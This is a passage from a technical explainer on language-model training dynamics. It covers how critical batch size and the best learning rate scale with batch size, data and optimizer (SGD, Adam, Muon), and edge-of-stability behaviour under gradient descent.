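The learning rate may explain the flattening. The 1B checkpoints came from roughly the first quarter of a 4-trillion-token run, when the learning rate was still near its peak. In the one-parameter bowl, the noise scale levels off at a constant learning rate and rises again if the rate falls. Bergsma and colleagues measured the loss after the learning rate had fallen to zero. Zhang and colleagues kept the rate constant but evaluated a running average of the parameters, which also removes much of the noise. If this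 explanation is right, the critical batch size should rise again in branches taken late in the learning-rate decay.

### Can both accounts hold?

For one model and one training recipe, the critical batch size can depend on both the loss and the number of training tokens. The loss falls as the model sees more tokens, so either number determines the other. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for the optimal batch size: at a fixed model size, finding the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data is equivalent to finding the one that needs the least data to reach a given loss. Bergsma and colleagues show that the loss and token accounts also agree across model sizes if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. An experiment can distinguish the two accounts only if it changes the relationship between loss and token count.

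The clearest test of whether critical batch size depends on loss or on data comes from models of different sizes that reach the same loss. In the fits of Bergsma and colleagues, a 150-million-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens and a 2.1-billion-parameter model trained on 4.2 billion both reach a loss of 2.6. The 2020 formula predicts a critical batch size of 2.1 million tokens for both, while the Power Lines law predicts 11 million for the small model and 2.7 million for the large one. Bergsma and colleagues' measurements favour the data-based account, because the critical batch sizes fell near a single line when plotted against data but on separate lines for different model sizes when plotted against loss.

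Aach and colleagues report results closer to the original view. In their dataset, both the noise scale and the critical batch size were roughly the same across model sizes at the same loss. The conflict may be smaller than it seems. If a larger model reaches a given loss with a quarter of the tokens, the square-root law predicts half the critical batch size. Each batch size they tested was double the previous one, so that difference is only one step between tested sizes.

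A loss-based account would fit most of the evidence if it were modified so that the critical batch size depended on the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss a model of its size can reach. In the loss laws discussed here, model size and data contribute separate terms, so this gap depends only on data. The critical batch size would therefore look independent of model size whenever the data is fixed.

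Schaipp's three-term law has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. Schaipp used it to redraw the comparisons of Zhang and colleagues and, like them, found that the curve of steps against batch size hardly changed with model size but shifted with the amount of data. This is a useful consistency check but not independent evidence about model size, because the model-size term nearly cancels when the target is the loss that each model reaches on a given amount of data.

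Because the law has two power-law terms, one for batch size and one for steps, it predicts that any critical batch size defined by a fixed percentage of extra data grows at the same rate as the optimal batch size, which scales as D^0.566 in Schaipp's main fit. In Power Lines, however, the critical batch size grows faster than the optimal one. More runs at very large batch sizes could show which is right.

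### Curvature and the optimizer

Even if the square-root law holds generally, its coefficient may vary. In the 10.4-billion-token runs of *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, training with a batch of 2 million tokens required the equivalent of only about 2.4% more data, whereas the Power Lines law would predict about 40%. The training method may account for much of this gap.

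The noisy quadratic model, from *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, shows how an optimizer can change the critical batch size. It extends the one-parameter bowl to many directions. In a direction with curvature h, the gradient noise has variance h/B, so sharper directions are noisier. Each SGD step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²h/B. The initial distance fades away, but the noise keeps coming, so the loss in that direction settles at

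ηh / (2B(2 − ηh)).

Suppose there is one direction with curvature 100 and a thousand with curvature 1, and we want the total loss to settle at 0.003. With a batch of 100, the learning rate must be about 0.0011, so each step covers 0.11% of the remaining distance in the flat directions. With a batch of 1,000, the learning rate can rise to 0.01, and training takes about one-ninth as many steps. Increasing the batch further helps much less. The sharp direction diverges at a learning rate of 0.02, so even an infinite batch could at most halve the number of steps.

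A preconditioner rescales the gradient to even out the curvature. If it divides each component by the square root of the curvature, the two kinds of direction behave as if their curvatures were 10 and 1. At a batch of 100, training is only about 9% faster, since noise is still the main limit. But the learning rate can now rise to 0.1 before the sharp direction becomes a problem, and the batch can grow to about 9,000, so the critical batch size is roughly nine times larger than without the preconditioner.

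Momentum has a similar effect. At small learning rates, momentum with μ = 0.9 behaves like plain SGD with a learning rate ten times higher, so it has no advantage once both are tuned. Its advantage is that it stays stable at higher learning rates. Plain SGD diverges when the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature, whereas momentum diverges above 2(1 + μ)/λ_max, which is 1.9 times higher. Combined with the tenfold increase in effective learning rate, this lets the flat directions move up to 19 times as fast per step, but that speed is usable only with a large batch.

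In the model, the critical batch size is also inversely proportional to the gap between the loss and its floor. Halving the target from 0.003 to 0.0015 doubles every batch size in the example. In the loss law that Schaipp quotes, the gap shrinks as D^(−0.366), which would make the critical batch size grow as D^0.37. Measured critical batch sizes also grow with D, but most grow faster. A real network is not a fixed quadratic, and its learning rate usually falls during training.

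### Muon

Muon takes steps of equal size in the strong and weak directions of each weight matrix. If the strong directions tend to be the sharp ones, Muon acts partly as a preconditioner and, based on the noisy quadratic model, should tolerate larger batches. Schaipp cites a 2025 study by Essential AI as showing that it does.

It is less clear how much larger the batches can be. Naganuma and colleagues' adaptive schedules saved a similar share of steps with AdamW and Muon, which doesn't suggest a large difference, but the researchers didn't measure critical batch size directly.

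The data laws in this section come from Adam or AdamW, so using them for Muon is an extrapolation. Schaipp leaves open how the three-term law would change with the optimizer. If only the coefficient changed, a few runs would be enough to correct it, but the exponent could change too. In the linear-regression theory, the exponent depends on how quickly curvature falls from one direction to the next. With b = 6, a preconditioner that reduces a from 3 to 1.5 raises the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.63.

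### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If it uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, an expert learns from one token in 16 on average, or about 250,000 tokens in a batch of 4 million. Other things being equal, the noise scale for the expert's weights, counted in tokens of the whole batch, is 16 times that of an ordinary layer. The attention layers and other shared parts still learn from every token, so the experts' noise scale alone doesn't determine the critical batch size of the whole model.

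There is little direct evidence on mixture-of-experts models. Bergsma and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2.5 reported studying how the best batch size scales in both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but gave no further details. Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model twice, once with a constant batch of 4 million tokens and once with a batch that grew in stages from 2 million to 6 million. The growing batch gave a lower loss throughout, which suggests that small batches are efficient early in training for these models too. Its later advantage is harder to interpret because both runs used the same constant learning rate, which favours larger batches late in training.

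## How the learning rate should change with batch size

Changing the batch size usually requires changing the learning rate too. Two rules are common. When the batch grows k-fold, the linear rule multiplies the learning rate by k, and the square-root rule multiplies it by √k. Theory supports the linear rule for plain SGD and the square-root rule for Adam, when the batch is small compared with the noise scale. Most measurements on language models are closer to the square-root rule, but they vary too much to treat either rule as exact.

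### The linear rule for SGD

The best learning rate for a single step is η_opt = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B). When B is much smaller than B_noise, this is approximately η_max B/B_noise, which is proportional to the batch size, as in the linear rule.

Adding up many steps gives the same rule. Suppose a run processes D examples in D/B steps, and G and Σ hardly change during the run. The total downhill movement is (D/B)ηG. The errors of the steps add up to a random displacement with covariance (D/B) × η²Σ/B, or Dη²Σ/B². Both depend on η and B only through η/B, so multiplying η and B by the same number changes neither.

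Increasing η as √B keeps the noise in each SGD step constant, because that noise has covariance η²Σ/B. However, this scaling doesn't account for a larger batch taking fewer steps to process the same data. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) recount that researchers wrongly believed for a few years that theory supported square-root scaling for SGD, even though the linear rule had worked in experiments.

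### Why Adam needs a smaller increase

Adam's divisor for a gradient component with true value G_i and noise scale B_i is about |G_i|√(1 + B_i/B). On average, the parameter therefore moves

η sign(G_i) / √(1 + B_i/B)

per step. Take a slope of 1 and single-example noise with a standard deviation of 10, so that B_i is 100. The average movement is about 0.10η with a batch of 1 and 0.20η with a batch of 4. Quadrupling the batch has doubled the movement per step without any change in η. The run now takes a quarter as many steps, so η must double for the parameter to travel as far on the same data.

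Comparing Adam with SGD gives the rule for larger batches as well. If every parameter has the same noise scale, B_noise, then Adam acts like SGD with a fixed rescaling of each parameter and a learning rate of η/√(1 + B_noise/B). The best rate for SGD is proportional to 1/(1 + B_noise/B). Adam's divisor already supplies the square root of that factor, so η has to supply only the other square root:

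η ∝ 1/√(1 + B_noise/B).

For small batches, the theoretical learning rate is proportional to √B, where B is the batch size. McCandlish and colleagues used a similar comparison to motivate square-root scaling for Adam. The comparison ignores momentum and assumes that the running average of squared gradients has settled.

### The stochastic differential equation argument

Malladi and colleagues derived the square-root rule differently, by approximating an optimizer's many small steps as one continuous motion. They used a stochastic differential equation, which describes something that drifts steadily while random noise pushes it around. If two combinations of learning rate and batch size lead to the same equation, the parameters should have nearly the same distribution after the same amount of data.

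The introductory case assumes that each parameter has a constant true gradient, g, and uses RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum. The noise in a batch gradient has standard deviation σ, which is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. When σ is much larger than g, RMSprop's divisor is close to σ, so each step is η/σ times the batch gradient, where η is the learning rate. After n steps, each parameter has moved by nηg/σ on average, with a variance of nη².

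Keeping the variance fixed requires the number of steps n to be proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. Keeping the average movement fixed as well requires η to be proportional to 1/σ, and therefore to √B, where B is the batch size. If the batch is 16 times larger, for example, the learning rate rises fourfold and the number of steps falls to one sixteenth, so the run processes the same number of examples.

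Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to Adam and to general smooth losses, and supported the rule with experiments on images and text. The derivation requires noise to dominate the gradient. In the introductory case, they showed that no such equation can exist when the gradient dominates. The rule also preserves the original run's behavior, so a poorly chosen learning rate leads to an equally poor one at the new batch size.

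*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) disputes the formal derivation for RMSprop because changing the batch size leaves the differential equation unchanged but alters the starting value of one of its variables. This difference may matter little in a long run, because the influence of the starting value fades as the running average takes in new gradients. The paper also considers the rule valid mainly near convergence, and it favors deriving rules by preserving a specific result, such as the loss at which training levels off. For SGD, that method again gives the linear rule.

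### Adam's other settings

Adam's running averages cover a fixed number of steps. The average of squared gradients is β₂ times its old value plus 1 − β₂ times the new square, so it covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps. If the batch grows 16-fold, those steps include 16 times as many examples. To preserve the dynamics, the average has to cover the same number of examples as before, so a k-fold larger batch requires replacing β₂ with about β₂ᵏ. For k = 16, this lowers β₂ from 0.999 to 0.984. Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the square root of this average before dividing by it. When gradient noise dominates, the square root shrinks by a factor of √k, and ε should shrink by the same factor.

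The same reasoning applies to β₁, which sets how quickly past gradients fade from the running average, but the result looks odd. A typical β₁ of 0.9 becomes 0.185 after a 16-fold increase in batch size, which leaves almost no momentum.

Experiments support the change to β₂ more than the change to β₁. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, searched over Adam's settings for batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. A β₁ of 0.9 worked well at every size, but the usual β₂ hurt training with small batches. Adjusting β₂ to keep its averaging window fixed in tokens removed the need to retune it. Under this rule, a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch of 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 at a batch of one.

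In an earlier experiment, batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When the experiment was repeated with β₂ adjusted, the small batches did as well as the large ones. Leaving β₂ unadjusted can also shift the learning rate that appears best.

### Rules that level off

The formulas for SGD and Adam are both special cases of

η(B) = η_∞ / (1 + B_turn/B)^α,

where η_∞ is the learning rate approached by very large batches and B_turn is the batch size around which the increase slows down. McCandlish and colleagues centred their searches on this formula, with α = 1 for SGD and momentum and α between 0.5 and 1 for Adam and RMSprop.

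A power law, η ∝ Bᵖ, is a straight line with slope p on a plot of log η against log B. The saturating formula is a curve, and its slope at a given point is its local exponent. Taking logarithms gives log η = log η_∞ − α log(1 + B_turn/B), and differentiating with respect to log B gives

local exponent = α B_turn / (B + B_turn).

| Batch size / B_turn | Local exponent, α = 1 | Local exponent, α = ½ |
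|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

A power law is therefore a good approximation only over a limited range, and the fitted exponent depends on that range. If a researcher trains with SGD and tests batch sizes from a tenth of B_turn to ten times B_turn, the best learning rate rises tenfold while the batch size rises a hundredfold. A straight-line fit on log-log axes then gives an exponent of about 0.5, which the researcher could easily mistake for evidence that SGD follows the square-root rule. With α = ½, the same range would give an exponent of about 0.25.

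McCandlish and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to an image classifier trained on photographed house numbers. The best learning rate was roughly 0.27B/(96 + B), so η_∞ was 0.27, B_turn was 96 and α was 1. Doubling the batch from 12 to 24 raises this rate by 80%, but doubling from 768 to 1,536 raises it by only 6%. In the theory, B_turn and the critical batch size are both approximately B_noise, but the average critical batch size for this kind of classifier was about 500. They acknowledged that their theory predicts learning rates less precisely than batch sizes. It is safer to fit B_turn separately than to assume it equals a measured critical batch size.

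### Adam's slow response

The square-root rule holds only if Adam's divisor reflects the noise at the current batch size. With β₂ = 0.999, the divisor takes about a thousand steps to respond. If noise dominates and the batch size quadruples partway through a run, the divisor should halve, but it falls by only 4% in the first 100 steps and 27% in the first 1,000. While the divisor has barely changed, Adam behaves like SGD with a fixed rescaling, so the linear rule applies. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that this lag pushes α above one half and may explain why the best α varied between tasks.

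The lag should matter less in most language-model training, where β₂ is often between 0.95 and 0.98. At 0.95, the divisor settles within about 100 steps. In a long run with a constant batch, even the slower average has time to adjust, unless the noise changes quickly.

### A rise and then a fall

For sign-based optimizers, the best learning rate might even fall as the batch grows. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, repeated the one-step calculation with the sign of each gradient component in place of the gradient itself. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian. The average sign of component i is then

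E_i = erf(√(B/2) × G_i/σ_i),

where σ_i is the standard deviation for one example and erf is a function that runs smoothly from −1 to 1. E_i is near zero when noise makes the sign almost random, and near 1 or −1 when the sign is almost always right. The best learning rate is

η = Σ E_i G_i / (Σ (1 − E_i²) H_ii + Σ E_i E_j H_ij),

where the last sum covers all pairs of parameters, including each parameter paired with itself.

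For small batches, every E_i grows as √B, so the numerator does too, which gives the square-root rule. The denominator is a constant, the sum of the diagonal curvatures H_ii, plus a term proportional to B from the interactions between different parameters. These interactions largely cancel when the signs are mostly random. As the signs become reliable, the parameters move together in a consistent direction, and the step has to be shorter if the loss curves sharply in that direction.

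Suppose there are 101 parameters, each with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1, and the Hessian entry for each pair of different parameters is 0.09. The best learning rate is then η = E/(1 + 9E²). It is 0.092 at E = 0.1, peaks at 0.167 at E = 1/3, and falls to 0.1 at E = 1, when every sign is right. If the off-diagonal Hessian entries were zero, the best rate would rise steadily to 1. The predicted fall therefore depends entirely on these entries, which most simplified theories leave out.

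Over the range where the signs are still unreliable, the researchers' approximation is

η(B) = η_peak / (½(√(B_noise/B) + √(B/B_noise))).

Here B_noise is a noise scale calculated for sign updates. The learning rate is highest at B = B_noise and falls to 80% of its peak at one quarter of that batch size and at four times it. For very large batches, the formula no longer applies, and the rate settles at a constant.

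Li and colleagues tested the prediction on two image classifiers and two language models. They trained each model to a chosen loss, continued for a fixed number of steps, and recorded which learning rate lowered the loss most. The best learning rate usually decreased once the batch size passed the predicted peak, and in one image classifier the peak moved to larger batches as training progressed. For the smaller language model, an ordinary square-root curve that levels off also fitted reasonably well.

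The continuation lasted 10 steps for one classifier, 50 for the other classifier and the smaller language model, and 300 for the larger language model. These tests therefore measured short-term progress, much as the theory does. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the loss after whole training runs and found no fall in the best learning rate. A larger batch leaves fewer steps in a whole run, which favours larger steps, and this could outweigh the effect that Li and colleagues measured. The two studies also used different optimizers, so the length of training may not be the only reason their results differ.

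### A derivation from convergence theory

Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, considered whole runs from the start. They used an upper bound on the size of the gradient that remains after training. It covers optimizers whose steps have a fixed length, including sign descent and Muon. With a budget of T tokens, a fixed momentum setting and a long enough run, the bound is approximately

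C₁B/(ηT) + C₂/√B + C₃η,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The first term is large when the run can't travel far enough, since T/B steps of length η cover a distance of ηT/B. The second is the effect of noise, and the third is the error from steps that are too long for the curvature. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

η = √(C₁B / (C₃T)).

This is the square-root rule again, but it doesn't come from noise, because the noise term doesn't contain η. A larger batch leaves fewer steps to cover the distance, so on that basis alone step length should grow linearly with batch size. But curvature penalizes longer steps, and the best compromise is to increase step length with the square root of batch size.

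Since T/B is the number of steps, the formula makes the best learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. If the batch size and the token budget both grow fourfold, the number of steps stays the same, and so does the best learning rate. The square-root rule therefore applies when comparing runs trained on the same number of tokens, while runs with the same number of steps should all have the same best learning rate.

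If momentum can also vary, the best learning rate instead grows linearly with B, and the best averaging window covers a fixed number of examples. The stochastic differential equation argument also fixes the windows in examples, but it gives a square root for Adam. In both cases, a k-fold larger batch leaves 1/k as many steps, so each step must be k times as long. Adam's divisor shrinks as the batch grows, which lengthens each step by a factor of √k, so the learning rate only has to grow by the remaining √k. Muon's steps have a fixed length before the learning rate is applied, so its learning rate must grow by the full factor of k.

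The same method gives the linear rule for SGD, in which the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size. Shulgin and colleagues assumed a constant learning rate and no weight decay (the gradual shrinking of parameters toward zero). Also, the learning rate that minimizes a bound on the gradient may not minimize the actual loss.

### Measured exponents

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports that the best learning rate grew with batch size B as B^0.558 in experiments with MuonH, a version of the Muon optimizer that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. Over the eightfold range of batch sizes tested, the fitted rate rises 3.2-fold, compared with 2.8-fold under the square-root rule and eightfold under the linear rule.

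The fitted best learning rates could be wrong by about 4%, but an error that large at one end of the range would change the exponent by only 0.02. The exponent may therefore really be above 0.5, though the difference has little practical effect here. At the largest batch, the square-root rule would set the learning rate 11% too low, which would reduce progress by just over 1% in the quadratic one-step model.

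Filatov and colleagues varied both the batch size and the number of tokens. They used Scion, a relative of Muon that treats the input and output layers differently, without momentum. For a 69-million-parameter model trained on about 2 to 137 billion tokens, the best rate was proportional to

B^(0.62 ± 0.05) × T^(−0.56 ± 0.05).

The researchers described the batch exponent as consistent with square-root scaling, although it differs from 0.5 by more than twice their error margin. The batch and data exponents nearly cancel, so doubling both batch and data raises the best rate by only about 4%. This fits the prediction that the best rate depends on the number of steps. The MuonH results fit less well, because the rate fell only as T^(−0.32) at a fixed batch size, so doubling both would raise it by about 18%.

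The measured exponents are close to the square-root rule's one half, but Adam's slow divisor, retuned momentum and saturation can't explain why they exceed it. Scion has no such divisor, and MuonH has none for the hidden-layer matrices. Filatov and colleagues used no momentum, and the MuonH runs kept it at 0.95. Saturation would lower the exponents.

Marek and colleagues obtained a very different result with Adam. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, in sequences of 512 tokens. Raising the batch size from 1 to 1,024 sequences required only about three times the learning rate, compared with 32 times under the square-root rule. The learning rate therefore grew roughly as the batch size to the power of 0.16.

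| Study | Optimizer | Parameters | Training tokens | Batch range (tokens) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | MuonH | 208 million | 10.4 billion | 256,000 to 2 million | 0.56 |
| Filatov and colleagues | Scion | 69 million | 2 to 137 billion | from 131,000 | 0.62 |
| Marek and colleagues | Adam | 30 million | 0.6 billion | 512 to 524,000 | about 0.16 |

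The batch range explains some of the gap, but probably not much. The saturating formula with α = ½ would give a threefold increase only if B_turn were about eight sequences, or 4,100 tokens. The Power Lines law gives a critical batch size of about 1.1 million tokens for this amount of data. With B_turn at that value, the formula predicts a 26-fold increase.

The token budget was small, but it was the same for every batch size. In the theory of Shulgin and colleagues, a small budget would change all the best learning rates by the same factor, so it would not change the exponent. It could still matter at the largest batches, because the long-run approximation may be poor for short runs. A batch of 1,024 sequences leaves only about 1,140 steps, compared with nearly 1.2 million at a batch of one.

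Differences in momentum settings are also a weak explanation. The best β₂ followed the rule that Malladi and colleagues derived. The best β₁ didn't, but averaging over more past gradients doesn't change how far Adam moves when the gradient is steady.

The most likely explanation is that the best learning rate for tiny batches is hard to locate. With a batch of one, every learning rate tested gave a nearly optimal loss, so a small random difference in loss could substantially shift the apparent optimum, and with it the ratio between the best learning rates at the smallest and largest batch sizes. If so, the result doesn't refute the square-root rule for large batches, but it does show the rule needn't be followed closely when the batch is reduced to a few sequences.

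A small experiment by Shulgin and colleagues shows how testing widely spaced learning rates can leave the scaling exponent uncertain. In a 160-million-parameter model trained with Adam on 5 billion tokens, the best learning rates were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 for batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512. The best rate rose tenfold as the batch size rose 16-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.8. But if neighbouring rates in the search were about three times apart, each optimum is uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction, and the exponent could be from about 0.4 to 1.2.

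Measurements disagree even more when the batch grows with the data. If the batch size B grows with the amount of data T as T^φ, the square-root formula predicts that the best learning rate changes as T^((φ−1)/2), which falls whenever φ is below 1. Filatov and colleagues found a φ of 0.45 and a rate that fell as T^(−0.28), almost exactly as predicted. However, Shulgin and colleagues list two studies in which the best rate rose with the data, as roughly T^0.3, where their formula predicts a fall. They say it is still unclear whether the experimental procedures, the assumptions or a loose bound are responsible.

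### Why one rule doesn't fit every direction

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* tuned Muon at one batch size, with AdamW for the parameters that Muon doesn't cover. It then tested hundreds of rules for adjusting the learning rates, weight decay and averaging windows to larger batches.

For language models trained on 1.7 billion tokens, starting from a batch of 128,000 tokens, the best single rule kept both learning rates fixed and increased the weight decay of the matrices linearly with batch size. For an image classifier, the best rule multiplied the learning rates by √k when the batch size grew by a factor of k, and kept weight decay fixed. Within the language-model experiments, square-root scaling was best at batch sizes of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, while fixed learning rates were best at 1 and 2 million. At those two largest sizes, the rules derived from theory did worse than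 leaving the settings unchanged.

Weight decay complicates the comparison. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight-decay setting. To keep the shrinkage per token constant, ηλ must grow in proportion to B. An experimenter can raise η, λ or both, so the measured learning-rate exponent depends partly on how they set λ. The problem does not arise in the MuonH and Scion experiments, because neither applied weight decay to the hidden matrices.

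The paper traces the failure of simple rules to differences between directions in the loss. It uses the noisy quadratic model, in which each direction has its own curvature h and single-example noise variance c. For sign descent without momentum, at a distance w from the minimum, the average sign of the gradient is

erf(hw√(B/(2c))).

If noise dominates, the average sign grows as √B, so the learning rate only has to grow as √B to keep the movement per example constant. If the gradient dominates, the average sign is already close to 1 and can't grow, so the learning rate has to increase linearly with B. The ratio h²/c determines which case applies.

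Suppose the batch size rises from 100 to 1,600 and the parameters are at a distance of 1 from the minimum. In a direction with curvature h = 1 and per-example gradient variance c = 10,000, the average sign of the gradient rises from about 0.08 to 0.31, so the learning rate must rise about 4.1-fold to keep the movement per example constant. In a direction with h = 10 and c = 100, the average sign is 1 at both batch sizes, so the learning rate must rise 16-fold, and no single learning rate can keep the movement per example constant in both directions.

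In this model, the best exponent rises toward 1 as the gradient becomes more reliable, whereas in the saturating formula it falls toward zero. They differ because the saturating formula gives the best single step from a given point, where curvature limits the step's length, while the sign-descent calculation is about how far the parameters must move in a run with a fixed amount of data and fewer steps. Both constraints apply in a real run, which is one reason to expect different exponents in different experiments.

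The paper's language-model experiment supports this account. When the researchers made the batch 16 times larger, they multiplied the learning rate by four, as the square-root rule requires. Keeping small-batch updates in the 16 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed up to 27% of the extra loss from the larger batch. The effect disappeared when they switched to the larger batch at step 11,000 or 12,000, with the learning rate already decaying. The researchers chose the directions by curvature alone, without measuring the noise in each, so the experiment confirms that a few sharp directions matter a great deal but doesn't test the predicted role of h²/c.

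The best choice of optimizer can also depend on batch size, even when every setting is retuned at each batch size. The same paper compared five optimizers this way, including SOAP and Shampoo, which rescale gradients using matrices estimated from earlier gradients. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens it fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's.

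## Why the stability limit is not a wall

Larger batches call for larger learning rates, and the usual theoretical maximum is the stability limit, 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature of the loss, also called the sharpness. The limit is exact for gradient descent with a constant learning rate on a fixed quadratic loss. Neural networks often train at or slightly above this limit for thousands of steps, because their curvature changes in response to the learning rate. Training can still diverge, but the learning rate at which it does is harder to predict.

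### Three thresholds

The stability limit is easy to confuse with two thresholds from the one-step calculation: the one-step optimum, η_opt, and twice that value, above which the next step raises the expected loss. In the example with curvatures 10 and 1, the three thresholds are:

| Threshold | Formula | Exact gradient | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step optimum | η_opt | 0.743 | 0.091 |
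| Zero expected progress | 2η_opt | 1.486 | 0.182 |
| Stability limit | 2/λ_max | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the exact gradient, the best single step is almost four times the stability limit. At a gradient of (0.2, 1), the parameters are 0.02 from the minimum in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat direction, so the loss is 0.50. A step with a learning rate of 0.743 multiplies the flat distance by 0.26 and the sharp distance by −6.4. The loss still falls to 0.12 because the sharp distance was so small. A second step at the same rate multiplies the sharp distance by −6.4 again and raises the loss to 3.4, and a third raises it to 141.

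When the gradient is exact, 2η_opt is never below the stability limit, because the curvature along the gradient can't exceed λ_max. Gradient noise can bring 2η_opt below the limit. With a batch of 100, a learning rate of 0.19 is above 2η_opt but below the stability limit. The next step raises the expected loss, but repeated steps don't diverge. If the noise stays the same, the loss settles at about 0.95, nearly twice its starting value.

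### The descent lemma

The guarantee behind the stability limit is called the descent lemma. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state it as follows. If the sharpness never exceeds some value ℓ anywhere, then every gradient-descent step satisfies

L(θ − ηG) ≤ L(θ) − ½ η(2 − ηℓ)|G|².

The proof replaces the curvature along the step with its largest possible value, ℓ. The guaranteed reduction in loss is largest at a learning rate of η = 1/ℓ and falls to zero at η = 2/ℓ.

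The lemma gives a sufficient condition for the loss to fall, so the loss can still fall at learning rates above 2/ℓ. In the example, ℓ is 10, so the limit is 0.2. At a rate of 0.1, the lemma guarantees a reduction of 0.052, and the actual reduction is 0.097. At 0.743, the lemma allows the loss to rise by as much as 2.1, but the loss falls by 0.386. The bound is loose because it assumes the highest curvature, while this gradient points mostly along the flat direction.

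On a fixed quadratic, a learning rate above the stability limit can lower the loss for a while, but growth along the sharp direction eventually dominates. In a neural network, the curvature varies across parameter space, and training can move to a region where it is lower and the same learning rate may be stable.

### Sharpness rises to meet the learning rate

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the exact gradient of the training loss. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they called progressive sharpening. In one image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6. The stability limit at the start was about 0.32, but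 a learning rate would have to be under 0.0009 to stay below the limit throughout training.

At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness rose only until it reached 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. On a true quadratic, the loss would have kept growing, but here it came back down and kept falling over the long run, with many short-term rises. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

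Training was always slower at learning rates small enough to stay below the stability limit. With the cross-entropy loss, a small network took 3,700 steps at one such rate and 1,000 steps at a larger one.

The learning rate seems to limit the sharpness. When the rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. Momentum changes the threshold but not the pattern. With ordinary momentum at μ = 0.9, the sharpness levelled off at 3.8/η. For Nesterov momentum, a variant that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, the corresponding threshold is about 1.36/η.

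The stability limit is nearly useless for choosing a learning rate from measurements made during training. A run at a learning rate of 0.01 settles at a sharpness of about 200, which gives a calculated limit of 0.01. A run of the same network at 0.005 settles at about 400, which gives a limit of 0.005. In both cases the limit matches the rate already in use and doesn't indicate whether a higher one would work.

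Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises during training. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only when the sharpness a model would settle at is above its initial sharpness and the learning rate is low enough to allow an increase. Some networks may therefore never reach the edge of stability.

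### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian and colleagues explained why training at the stability limit doesn't diverge. Their explanation depends on the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which the one-step theory leaves out.

Let u be a unit vector along the sharpest direction, S the sharpness, and ∇S the gradient of the sharpness, which points toward parameters where the loss curves more steeply. If the parameters are displaced by a distance d along u, the gradient of the loss becomes approximately

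G + dSu + ½ d²∇S.

The middle term pulls the parameters back along u and produces the oscillation. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness. It depends on d², so the pushes from the two sides of the oscillation add up instead of cancelling.

Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two quantities, the displacement d and the amount s by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. At each step,

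d ← −(1 + ηs)d

s ← s + η(α − ½βd²).

Here α is the rate at which moving downhill raises the sharpness, −GᵀS′ with S′ = ∇S, and β is |∇S|². The first equation is ordinary gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature 2/η + s. Together they produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While d is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once s is positive, each swing is larger than the last.
3. When |d| exceeds √(2α/β), the push toward lower sharpness outweighs the rise, and s starts to fall.
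4. When s becomes negative, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose η is 0.01, α is 50 and β is 1,000,000. The sharpness rises by 0.5 per step. Twenty steps after it passes the stability limit of 200, it reaches 210, and each swing is 10% larger than the one before. The rise in sharpness and the reduction caused by the swings balance at a displacement of 0.01. If the swings reach 0.03, the sharpness drops by 4 per step, eight times as fast as it rose, which explains why recovery from a spike can be abrupt.

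On a true quadratic, the sharpness is the same everywhere, so β is zero and nothing stops the swings from growing. Whether the limit is a wall therefore depends on the term the quadratic approximation omits. Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis covers a single unstable direction.

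### A recovery with two parameters

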